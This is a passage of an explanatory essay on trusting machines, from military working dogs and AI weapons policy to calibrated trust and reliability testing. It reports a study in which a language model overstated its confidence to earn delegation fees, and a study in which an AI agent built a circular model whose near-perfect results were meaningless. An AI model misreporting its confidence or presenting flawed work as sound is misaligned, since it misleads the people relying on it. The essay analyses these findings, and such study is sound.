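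Armed forces test their dogs as well as relying on handlers' feel for them. The U.S. Army's *Army Regulation 190–12* requires initial and annual certification and quarterly checks on training, and sets out how to recertify after a demonstrated lack of proficiency. At Luke Air Force Base in Arizona, according to the 56th Fighter Wing Public Affairs' *K-9*, certification confirms that a dog can detect explosives or narcotics, and that dog and handler are proficient as a team. A handler's feel for the dog guides her decisions at work after both have passed. Working dogs are therefore a good model for combining familiarity with testing, but not for replacing testing. The Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Test & Evaluation, Validation & Verification* contains a similar idea for machines, validation with more field work and a new definition of "certification".

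### The argument from competition

Another argument for relying on machines before the proof is complete is that rivals may not wait for it. US Air Force planners already feared this in 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that US defence officials have said the country may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. These weapons select and attack targets without further human action.

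US policy has moved in this direction. In a January strategy for the Department of War (2026), also called the Department of Defense, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate, and set up a monthly board that can waive requirements not fixed by statute. He said in a speech that such barriers are now "treated as operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a debate in which the team in favour of speed argued that falling behind technologically was the most dangerous risk.

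The rule for delegation shows what kind of argument this is. Let *w* be the cost of doing without the machine while a rival has one. It adds to the cost of leaving the task to a person, so delegation is now cheaper when

***p* > *h* − (*s* + *w*)/*L*.**

In the earlier example, with *L* = 1,000, *h* = 0.99 and *s* = 20, the threshold was 0.97. If *w* is 30, it falls to 0.94. A machine with *p* = 0.95 then becomes worth using, although it makes as many mistakes as before.

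Competition therefore lowers the standard a machine has to meet without giving anyone a reason to think better of the machine. A commander may become more willing to depend on it, and in that sense trust it more, but because refusing to use it now has worse consequences. Hegseth's sentence fits this reading, since he asked the department to accept a risk without asking it to believe the risk was small.

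The distinction affects whether people keep checking the machine. Someone who has come to believe that it is reliable has a reason to stop, while someone who has knowingly accepted a machine that errs one time in 20 has more reason to check than before. At *L* = 1,000, a check that catches half of this machine's errors saves 25 per task on average, compared with 10 for the machine with *p* = 0.98.

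Competition does matter to trust itself when soldiers refuse to use a machine that works, because their army then incurs *w* and gains nothing. But this is a reason to believe good evidence that the machine works, and it assumes that somebody has that evidence.

Haste may not give an advantage either. A rival gains from uncertified drones only if they work, and loses if they attack its own troops. US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that cutting back safeguards for autonomous weapons risked friendly fire and harm to civilians in allied countries. Such an incident could lead an ally to restrict US access to its bases or airspace, so adversaries would have a motive to manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing one. Gallego's point implies that the loss *L* in the rule is larger, and that *p* is lower than estimates from tests without an adversary. If *L* doubles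 to 2,000 in the example, the threshold rises to 0.965, and the machine with *p* = 0.95 is again not worth using.

An army in a hurry can also test faster, or make an open exception. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service described it in March 2026, let the deputy secretary waive the senior-level review in cases of urgent military need. A commander can then use the weapon without anyone claiming that it passed. In June, President Trump signed a memorandum that ordered the directive revised within 90 days and called for faster adoption of AI across the national security agencies. The memorandum also requires agencies to test systems before deployment and monitor them in use, according to *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's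 chief responsible AI officer, reads it as treating speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, doubts that people will trust the White House to carry out the safeguards.

What officials measure will influence which of the two they get. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the January strategy for measuring success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability or performance. This is somewhat unfair, because Hegseth also ordered measures of the effect on missions, but he named no measure of reliability. Officials whose funding depends on usage also have little reason to report that soldiers are right to hold back.

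### Where people and dogs are poor models

One objection to the comparison with people comes from Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works*, which argues that people can largely predict one another because they share human experience, and that they share none of it with AI. A blogger replied with *Why humans can't trust humans* (2023), which repeats the essay's opening almost word for word but with humans as the "alien minds". The parody is a fair reply to the claim that opacity alone rules out trust, but it does not answer the point about shared experience.

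The forum post *Reasons not to trust AI* develops that point by arguing that evolution has tuned people's sense of trust to subtle cues that are hard to fake, such as the nervousness most people show when they lie. An AI system on a video call could have an honest person's manner without whatever makes that manner a sign of honesty in people. Dogs are closer to people in this respect, since people have bred them for thousands of years and most handlers can recognise a frightened dog.

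Wood could reply that pilots and tank commanders develop a feel for machines, which have no evolutionary history. But worn machinery often runs hot or makes a noise before it fails. Tom Gaines and Amanda Mercier of the US Army's 1st Special Forces Command, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, note that an AI system may give no sign that it is being used outside its limits and answer as usual. Handlers would then have no warnings to learn from, however familiar they were with the system. Gaines and Mercier want designers to build in alerts for unreliable results, so engineers would have to supply part of what Wood expects handlers to sense.

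### Copies that fail together

Working dogs fail one at a time, and the U.S. Navy's *OPNAVINST 5585.2B* (1997) defines a working-dog team as one certified dog and one certified handler. An army, however, can install the same AI model on thousands of vehicles. Wood recognises that a network can spread a single failure to all of them, and wants such systems tied much more closely to their handlers than dogs are.

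Copies of a detector can fail together even when no network connects them. Suppose ten dogs each miss explosives in 2 searches out of 100, independently of one another. If all ten search the same building, three or more will miss the explosives in fewer than one case in 1,000. Ten copies of a detector that share a blind spot could have the same average error rate, but all ten would miss in 2 cases out of 100. Extra copies would therefore add almost nothing to the safety of the search, unlike extra dogs.

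*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measures the effect for language models on 50 forecasting questions. If the errors of *n* forecasters have an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

***n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)**

independent ones. For copies of the same model, the correlation was 0.68, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten such agents answered 67.6 per cent of the questions correctly, no better than the 70.2 per cent of a single agent working alone. For different models, the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten of them worth about 2.2.

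Buying from several suppliers helps, but not much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models agreed with one another more than with the correct answers, and that the problem was worse among larger models and among models from the same company. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which used simulated financial markets, finds that sharing a supplier had no effect, but that two highly capable models from different companies erred together more than two weak ones did. The papers' findings on suppliers differ, but both suggest that shared errors increase as models improve. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends that auditors compare how models behave instead of counting suppliers. All of these results concern language models and may not carry over to the systems that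 guide drones.

Identical copies do have one advantage over dogs, because a fault in one copy is probably present in all of them, so one handler's discovery can protect everybody else. A handler can learn little about other dogs from one dog's fear of gunfire. Sharing discoveries works if handlers can report faults quickly and somebody can pause the whole fleet, but it does not help if every copy encounters the same trigger at about the same time.

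### Updates and rare conditions

Dogs also change slowly, while a software update can change a system's behaviour overnight. Hegseth directed that the Department of War should be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. A handler who has spent six months with one model may know little about its successor, and she will not have seen it trained, because private companies train these models. Luke Air Force Base recertifies its dog teams when the group commander changes, even though the dog and handler stay the same, and switching to a new model is a bigger change, more like switching to a new dog.

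Before its revision, the Pentagon's directive required new tests after a change to an autonomous weapon's operating state, for example through machine learning. Even if those tests renew the weapon's certificate, its handlers need practice to become familiar with it again. They could keep the old version until they know the new one, but that would cause the delay that Hegseth wants to abolish. The argument from competition therefore conflicts with the argument from familiarity, because an army that hurries has less time to get to know its machines.

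Familiarity also comes mostly from ordinary conditions. Suppose a dangerous condition occurs on one mission in 1,000. A handler who has completed 200 missions has about an 82 per cent chance of never having met it, so she faces the same shortage of examples as the engineers who test the system. Wood answers that handlers who try to break a system in training will meet more failures than ordinary use would produce, and that people who know a system well also know they cannot be sure how it will behave somewhere new.

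These answers are good when the handler can see that conditions have changed, as when a system trained in forests is sent to a desert. But Wood also lists electronic attacks and poisoned training data among the causes of failure, and in those cases everything may look normal to the handler. Hundreds of uneventful missions will then have made her confident when she shouldn't be.

### Keeping the option to refuse

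Wood argues that combat often leaves no time to read explanations, so handlers need well-trained gut feelings as a faster check. If machines keep getting faster, gut feelings will become too slow as well, a problem the essay in Scientific American anticipates. The Pentagon's approach at the time was to keep a person either "in the loop", where the machine cannot act until the person approves, or "on the loop", where the person can interrupt it. The essay's author doubts that either will last once AI systems are nested inside one another and decide too quickly for anyone to step in, and argues that researchers should make AI explainable and align it with human expectations before then, because afterwards there will be "no option other than to trust AI".

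People would then rely on the machines whether or not they trusted them. That would end handling, because Wood considers stepping in before a tragic mistake one of a handler's most central jobs. Anyone who accepts his argument therefore has a reason to resist deployments in which nobody can step in.

Organisations can lose the option to refuse even when machines are slow enough to stop. Nguyen describes the US government as among the largest customers of a technology that it did not design and "cannot easily walk away from". On his account, Trump's memorandum is meant to preserve that option by requiring that agencies be able to cut off a system as soon as it goes wrong, and by quickly bringing in several competing suppliers. Competing suppliers are a weaker safeguard than they appear, because their systems tend to make the same errors. An army can safely cut off its targeting system only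 if its soldiers can still do the work themselves. That takes regular practice, which will look like a waste of time for as long as the system runs well.

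## The case for matching trust to measured reliability

Soldiers who can still do a targeting system's work by hand have to decide on each mission whether to do so. Most researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, would say the decision depends on how reliable the system is at that task in those conditions. Their goal is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with that reliability. *The More You Know* (2019), a study of automated driving, credits the idea to a 1987 paper by the human-factors researcher Bonnie Muir.

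On this view, a campaign to increase people's trust in machines is as misguided as one to reduce it. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, point out that Americans tell pollsters they are wary of AI, while some drivers have fallen asleep in cars that needed their attention. Encouraging everyone to trust machines more would worsen those drivers' overreliance, and warning everyone to trust them less might discourage people from using reliable machines.

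### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between how much a person trusts a machine and what the machine can do. If a system that reads X-rays finds 90 per cent of fractures and a doctor expects it to find 90 per cent, her trust is well calibrated. If she expects 99 per cent she overtrusts it, and if she expects 70 per cent she undertrusts it.

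Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with a system's capability. Suppose the hospital has another system that finds only 60 per cent of fractures, and the doctor expects the good system to find 85 per cent and the poor one 80 per cent. Her resolution is low, because a large difference in capability only slightly changes her trust.

Specificity is how closely trust depends on the particular part of the machine or the particular time. A doctor with high functional specificity knows that the system reads wrists well and ribs badly, so she checks the ribs herself. Temporal specificity is how quickly trust responds to changes in the system's performance. If the hospital replaces its X-ray equipment and the system reads the new images badly, a doctor with high temporal specificity becomes more careful that afternoon, while one with low temporal specificity takes months to adjust.

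A person's trust can match a system's average reliability and still be wrong for every kind of case. Suppose a system finds 99 per cent of wrist fractures and 81 per cent of rib fractures, and a doctor sees equal numbers of each. If she expects it to find 90 per cent of both, she is right on average, but she will waste time rechecking wrists and miss broken ribs.

Lee and See also give a reason to distinguish the quality of trust from its quantity. In one experiment they review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, though they say the idea needs more investigation.

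### How experience changes trust

Muir expected trust in a machine to grow as psychologists thought it grew between couples. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Lee, 2020) describes three stages. Trust rests first on predictability, meaning that the machine acts consistently, then on dependability, the sense that one can count on the machine as a whole, and finally on faith that it will cope with situations it has not yet faced.

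*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) tested this with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Operators had to heat the milk enough to pasteurise it without burning it, and could run the pumps by hand or leave them on automatic. Some pumps responded accurately and others with errors. The operators' ratings suggested the reverse of Muir's order, with faith first and predictability last. Lee rebuilt the plant in software, repeated the experiment with twelve students and then with a group of engineering students, and adapted it to a driving simulator. Dependability generally predicted trust best from beginning to end. The groups were small, so the order remains unsettled, and trust may not grow in stages at all.

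Other results from the milk plant matter more for calibration. Any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced operators' trust, even an error that didn't affect the plant's performance. Distrust of one function of a pump spread to another function of the same pump, but not to separate equipment. The more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned findings like these into a formula. It gives each person two running totals, *a* for the machine's successes and *b* for its failures:

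**trust = *a*/(*a* + *b*).**

Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount to *b*. Their starting values represent the person's attitude before any experience. This is called the Beta model because the formula is the average of a beta distribution, a curve that describes an uncertain quantity between 0 and 1.

Suppose an operator starts with *a* = *b* = 1, which puts her trust at 0.5. A success adds 1 to *a*, but a failure adds 3 to *b*, because failures make a stronger impression on her. After nine successes and one failure, *a* is 10 and *b* is 4, so her trust is 10/14, or about 0.71, even though the machine has been right 90 per cent of the time.

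Part of the shortfall comes from her cautious start and disappears with experience, but the rest is permanent. If the machine's reliability is *r*, and a success and a failure carry weights *w*ₛ and *w*_f, trust settles in the long run at

***rw*ₛ/(*rw*ₛ + (1 − *r*)*w*_f).**

For this operator that is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75.

| Experience with a machine that is right 90% of the time | Trust if a failure counts the same as a success | Trust if a failure counts three times as much |
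|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 100 tasks | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Long run | 0.90 | 0.75 |

In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.97, an operator should delegate the job to a machine with *p* = 0.98. But if she counts each failure three times, her trust will settle at 0.94. If she uses that as her estimate of *p*, she will never delegate the job, however long she watches the machine.

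Guo and Yang's scale runs from no trust to complete trust, and someone who thinks a missed threat would be a disaster might rate a machine 0.75 even though she knows it is right nine times in ten. Her lower rating then reflects how bad an error would be, which the delegation rule already includes as *L*. She would make a mistake only if she used 0.75 as the machine's reliability in that rule, because she would then be counting the harm twice.

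Guo and Yang tested the model on the ratings of 39 people who had supervised four simulated drones. The drones flagged possible threats with a reliability of 70, 80 or 90 per cent, and the participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model predicted each person's ratings from their first ten ratings, one further rating every ten trials and the other 38 people's data. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. Failures generally carried more weight than successes, though the three-to-one ratio in the example is only an illustration.

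The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang sorted participants into people whose trust followed the model, "oscillators" whose trust swung, and "disbelievers" whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. Four participants almost always reported very low trust, and a better record from the drones would do little to change that.

The model also assumes that people learn at once whether each task succeeded. If they do not, the same arithmetic can produce overtrust. Suppose the operator notices only one in ten of the machine's failures and counts the rest as successes. Her trust will settle at about 0.97, although the machine is right only 90 per cent of the time and she gives each failure she notices triple weight. If trust also makes her monitor less, as in the milk plant, she will notice even fewer failures and trust the machine still more.

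### Machines that report their own confidence

A person who sees only a machine's successes and failures learns its average reliability. If the machine also reported how likely it is to be right on each task, she could trust it on some tasks and not on others.

Suppose eight in ten tasks are easy, and a machine is right 99 per cent of the time on easy tasks and 80 per cent of the time on hard ones. Its average is about 95 per cent, below the threshold of 97 per cent, so a person who cannot tell the tasks apart should do all of them herself, at a cost of 30 each. If the machine accurately labels each task as easy or hard, she can delegate the easy ones at an expected cost of 10 each and do the hard ones herself at 30, which reduces her average cost to 14.

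Now suppose the machine labels half of the hard tasks as easy. If she believes the labels, her average cost is 31, slightly more than the 30 she would face without a machine. If she knows how often the labels are wrong, she can calculate that the machine gets just under 97 per cent of the "easy" tasks right, and decide not to rely on it for any of them. Her cost then returns to 30, so scepticism prevents the loss but cannot recover the benefit of accurate labels.

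Labels can be wrong because the machine estimates its own reliability badly, or because whoever trained it had a reason to want them to be high. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study an AI agent that earns a fee for every task a user delegates, whether or not it succeeds. The user can do the task herself, which is reliable but takes more effort. She sees how well the agent performs only when she delegates.

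They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium of this game. In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would blame bad luck when a failure followed a confident report. The agent could then exaggerate its confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation. An agent that cares about future fees may exaggerate less often, but only where one failure could make the user stop trusting it.

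Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and gave it its true chance of success on each task, so that a false report could not be an honest mistake. It reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail. They also gave it real multiple-choice mathematics questions without the odds. When they asked for its confidence outside the game, its confidence averaged 82 per cent and it answered 73 per cent of the questions correctly. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 19. Answers reported with at least 90 per cent confidence were right 87 per cent of the time outside the game and 74 per cent inside it.

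They calculate that, in the version with known odds, a user who believed the model's reports would lose 68 per cent of what she could have gained from an honest agent. About 71 per cent of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how the model reported, for the same reason that scepticism did not help with the mislabelled tasks.

The user in these calculations was a mathematical rule, and the game lasted only two rounds. The agent was rewarded for being used rather than for being right, an incentive not every developer would choose. Some scoring rules reward a forecaster most for giving honest probabilities, but the user in the game could not impose one. A buyer of AI systems sometimes can, by tying payment to results. Without such an arrangement, a confidence report is a claim to check against outcomes, and the person reading it needs to know what the supplier gains if she accepts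 it.

### What people say and what they do

Calibrating people's trust in a machine improves a team's work only if it also changes how much they rely on the machine. Operators in the milk plant used the automation when they trusted it and took over when they didn't. Recent studies of AI systems have found a weaker link between trust and reliance.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 professionals at a technology company as they used an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The dataset did not record who had left, so the agent usually invented that record from some of the data and then "predicted" it from the same data. The results looked nearly perfect but were meaningless. People's stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed in the work. Those who had reported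 more trust beforehand finished more confident in the result, but their work was no better. Eleven of the 20 submitted work with the circular flaw, and none of the participants with little expertise in data science recognised it in their own model, so in terms of the Beta model they were counting a failure as a success.

With 20 participants, a weak relationship could easily be due to chance, and Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses. But other studies had similar results. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), between 38 and 44 per cent of participants changed a decision from approval to rejection after talking to an AI system, whether or not the designers had made it warm or fitted its advice to the context. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the system's competence predicted this change, and the effect was small. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We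 Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but turned to AI more. They did so because they were afraid of looking incompetent in front of a person, and better information about the AI's accuracy would not have removed that fear.

Some of the gap between reported trust and behaviour may come from how researchers measure trust. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, note that questionnaires usually come after a session, when trust may have changed, and ask mainly about the machine's qualities, while behaviour also depends on the risk at the time. In their study, 28 people supervised simulated rescue drones and could update a trust rating whenever they liked. The quality of the system's recommendations switched between good and poor every three minutes without warning. People acted more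 trustingly when they reported more trust. The study predates today's AI agents, but these measurement problems could explain some of the recent mismatches. They do not explain the students' behaviour, because the students' reasons for using AI had little to do with how much they trusted it.

The safer course is to measure reliance directly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) recommends checking, case by case, whether people accept the machine's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, because overall rates can mislead. Suppose an agent is right 90 times in 100 and a programmer accepts 90 of its answers, chosen at random. Her acceptance rate matches the agent's reliability, but on average she accepts 9 wrong answers and rejects 9 right ones. That is 18 mistakes, compared with 10 if she had accepted everything. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) similarly argues that a high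 or low trust score cannot establish good judgement, which depends on whether a person's trust changes with the evidence and whether their actions suit the risk of the task.

### When nobody knows the reliability

The main objection to calibrating trust is that it requires knowing how reliable the machine is. In Guo and Yang's data, the experimenters had set the drones' reliability themselves. A new machine has no track record, and a machine moved to new conditions has one only from its old conditions. Testing can only partly make up for the missing record, so people told to trust such a machine exactly as much as it deserves don't know how much that is.

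A record of reliability can do harm when it leads people to trust a different system. Christianson and colleagues use the example of Boeing's 737 Max airliner. Boeing had moved the engines, which changed how the aircraft flew, and added software to make it handle like the older 737. Some problems appeared in testing, but according to Christianson and colleagues, Boeing trusted the software because the company's earlier flight-control systems had been reliable. In October 2018, a false sensor reading led the software to push a Lion Air jet into repeated dives, and all 189 people on board died. A second 737 Max crashed in a similar way a few months later.

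In the Beta model, a long record makes trust accurate if the machine stays the same, but dangerously slow to adjust if it changes. After 1,000 tasks with a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, the operator in the earlier example has a trust of 0.75. If a software update then makes the machine fail ten times in a row, her trust falls only to 0.73. If the same ten failures had come after her first ten tasks, her trust would have fallen from 0.71 to 0.23. Guo and Yang list constant machine ability among the assumptions that future work should relax. The operator could give less weight to old results, but then her trust would rest on fewer tasks and vary more by chance.

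Defenders of calibration can reply that people can set trust separately for each task and revise it as they learn, instead of giving a machine one permanent figure. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, develops this approach for AI agents. Before delegating, a person or another agent would consider how serious a failure would be, how easily someone could check the result, and whether anyone could undo it. The amount of oversight would depend on the answers and change with conditions.

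The delegation rule shows why this helps when *p* is uncertain. Suppose a new agent is known only to handle between 70 and 99 per cent of emails correctly. A person would get 99 per cent right, and delegating saves effort worth 20. If the agent only drafts the emails and a bad draft causes a loss of 50, the threshold is 0.99 − 20/50, or 0.59. Every value in the range is above it, so the person should delegate. If the agent also sends the emails and a bad one causes a loss of 2,000, the threshold rises to 0.98. That falls within the range, so the same evidence no longer shows whether to delegate. The person can start with drafts, count the mistakes and allow sending later if the record is good enough. Christianson and colleagues recommend something similar for the armed forces. They suggest introducing AI gradually, in training and before full certification, so that operators learn its faults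 where mistakes do little harm.

This is a good answer for tasks that people can check or undo, but it relies on someone noticing the mistakes, and the professionals in Ma and colleagues' study often missed a serious one. An agent's record of drafting emails is also only partial evidence of how well it would handle sending them, since it may then get replies unlike any it dealt with while drafting.

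The reply is weakest where a mistake is serious, permanent and hard to detect in time. Tomašev and colleagues say that tasks whose results are hard to verify need either a highly trusted agent or expensive, labour-intensive oversight, and that when the consequences are serious, the cost of oversight may make a human cheaper. A weapon that selects its own targets can start with low-stakes work only in exercises, and its operators would have to judge from those exercises how it will behave against an enemy trying to deceive it.

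## How much trust testing can establish

Defenders of proof, of trust beyond the proof and of calibration disagree about how much people can learn about a machine by testing it, including whether exercises can show how a weapon will behave in war. Part of the answer is arithmetic, though, and all of them have to accept it. Testers need a few thousand trials to find out whether a machine fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, but they would have to run one machine for hundreds of thousands of years to find out whether it fails less than once in a billion hours.

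### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails at each task with probability *f*, however it did on the others. Its chance of completing *n* tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A tester who has just watched such a run wants to know how large *f* could still be. By convention, she rules out any value that would have given the run less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value left satisfies

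(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is very close to −*f*, so

***f* ≈ 3/*n*.**

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 95 per cent describes her method rather than the machine. If the true rate were 3/*n* or higher, she would see no failures in *n* trials no more than one time in 20.

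To show that a machine fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, she therefore needs about 3,000 tasks without a failure. If the machine fails once, she needs about 4,700 tasks in total, and if it fails twice, about 6,300. The machine also has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 3,000 tasks, a third of the permitted rate, has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 3,000 without a failure.

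In the earlier example of delegation, the machine should get the job if it is right more than 97 per cent of the time, and about 100 error-free tasks are enough to show that. If an error is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 98.8 per cent, and the test needs about 250 error-free tasks. The threshold never rises above 99 per cent, the person's own reliability, so about 300 error-free tasks would be enough however bad an error is. Long tests become necessary when the person who does the job now hardly ever fails. Littlewood and Strigini, two researchers on software reliability, similarly argue that even a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk, because human surgeons fail fairly often.

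### What a clean record predicts

A Bayesian calculation gives the chance that a machine will keep working, which the rule of three does not. The calculation needs a starting belief, called a prior. The simplest, the uniform prior, treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

Averaged over all those rates, the chance of *n* successes in a row is 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance of *n* + *m* in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a machine with *n* straight successes will go on to have *m* more:

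**(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).**

A machine that has completed 3,000 tasks without a failure has a 99.97 per cent chance of completing the next one. Its chance of completing another 3,000 without a failure is 3,001/6,001, or just over 50 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the same result for machines that run continuously. An observer who knows nothing about a system beforehand and sees it run for some time without failing should give it an even chance of running that long again.

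The uniform prior is the Beta model of trust with *a* = *b* = 1, provided that a failure counts the same as a success. In this model, tests can bring two people who start with different levels of trust close to agreement. Suppose a sceptic starts with the uniform prior and an optimist starts with *a* = 99 and *b* = 1, as if she had already seen 98 more successes. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, the sceptic expects one failure in about 3,000 tasks and the optimist expects one in 3,100.

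Now suppose the optimist sets *a* to a billion because she believes the machine fails only once in a billion tasks. After the same 3,000 tasks, her estimate is almost unchanged, while the sceptic again expects one failure in 3,000. Both have reasoned correctly from the evidence, yet their estimates differ by a factor of more than 300,000. They can only argue about her reasons for choosing that starting value.

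### One failure in a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that airliners suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. This is less extreme than it sounds, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure over 30 years. The requirement excluded software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini thought unreasonable when engineers had to give numbers for everything else, but they showed that nobody could test software to that level.

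By the rule of three, a tester would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years for one unit. Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA worked out a similar case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They asked how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The wait is more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

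Fixing faults as they appear does not overcome the limits of testing. Littlewood and Strigini followed the debugging of a command and control system from its 40th failure to its 130th. The estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Testers find the faults that show up often, which leaves the ones that rarely do. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

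### Adding other evidence to tests

If testing can't produce such confidence, most of it has to come from what engineers believed before the test. Suppose they want to conclude, after a 1,000-hour test, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, they must already have believed that it had an even chance of running for 999,000 hours.

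Engineers could base such a belief on the developer's record. If a company's last eight products all met the standard, the formula gives the ninth a 9/10 chance of meeting it too, which is well short of near-certainty. The formula also assumes that the ninth product is like the others. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure how similar two pieces of software are, and asked whether building an automatic landing system resembles building electronic flight controls. A proof can give more confidence, but it covers only a formal description of the product and its surroundings, a limit it shares with run-time assurance and proof checkers. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining a good development record with a long test without failures helps, but not dramatically.

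Another approach is to have separate teams write three programs for the same job and use the output that at least two of them agree on. Suppose each program fails once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second. If the programs fail independently, two will fail on the same run about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard to handle correctly, so programmers working separately still make mistakes on them.

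Testers also cannot easily establish that programs fail independently. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who took this result as a sign of independence would overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

Strigini and Fenton's *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety* (1996) still judged it impossible to demonstrate very high dependability in software before it goes into use. The safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but it also says ultra-high reliability is hard to show this way, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out.

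Littlewood later found a partial way round the problem with the computer scientist John Rushby, which *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains. It suits systems such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor, where either of two channels can do the job. One channel is complex, and engineers test it. The other is so simple that it may have no faults at all. Then

**chance that both fail ≤ chance that the complex channel fails × chance that the simple one has any fault.**

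If tests show that the complex channel fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and experts are 99.9 per cent sure that the simple one is faultless, the chance that the system fails on a given demand is less than one in a million. These two figures can be multiplied, unlike the failure rates of the three programs, because the difficulty of a demand can make two imperfect programs fail together but does not affect whether the simple channel contains a fault.

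About 3,000 tests can support the first number. The second number is a judgement about a proof or a design. Another expert might put it at 90 per cent, which would make the system's guaranteed failure rate 100 times worse. The method greatly reduces how much people have to believe without tests, but they still have to justify the rest.

### Driverless cars

Human drivers set a demanding safety standard, because they cause few deaths per mile. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock used that figure to calculate how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety.

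| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than people's, if the cars have no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' rate to within 20%, if it is about the same as people's | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below people's, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

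The figure of 275 million miles comes from applying the rule of three to a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. When Kalra and Paddock published their analysis, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars, and recommended other kinds of testing, pilot schemes, and regulations designed to change as evidence came in.

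Google's project became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the smallest of Kalra and Paddock's figures for deaths. But that figure applies only if nobody dies, and Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to test deaths separately. In March, the company said its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million a week, the 11 billion miles needed to detect a 20 per cent improvement would take 53 years. A growing fleet would get there sooner, and a much larger improvement would take fewer miles to detect.

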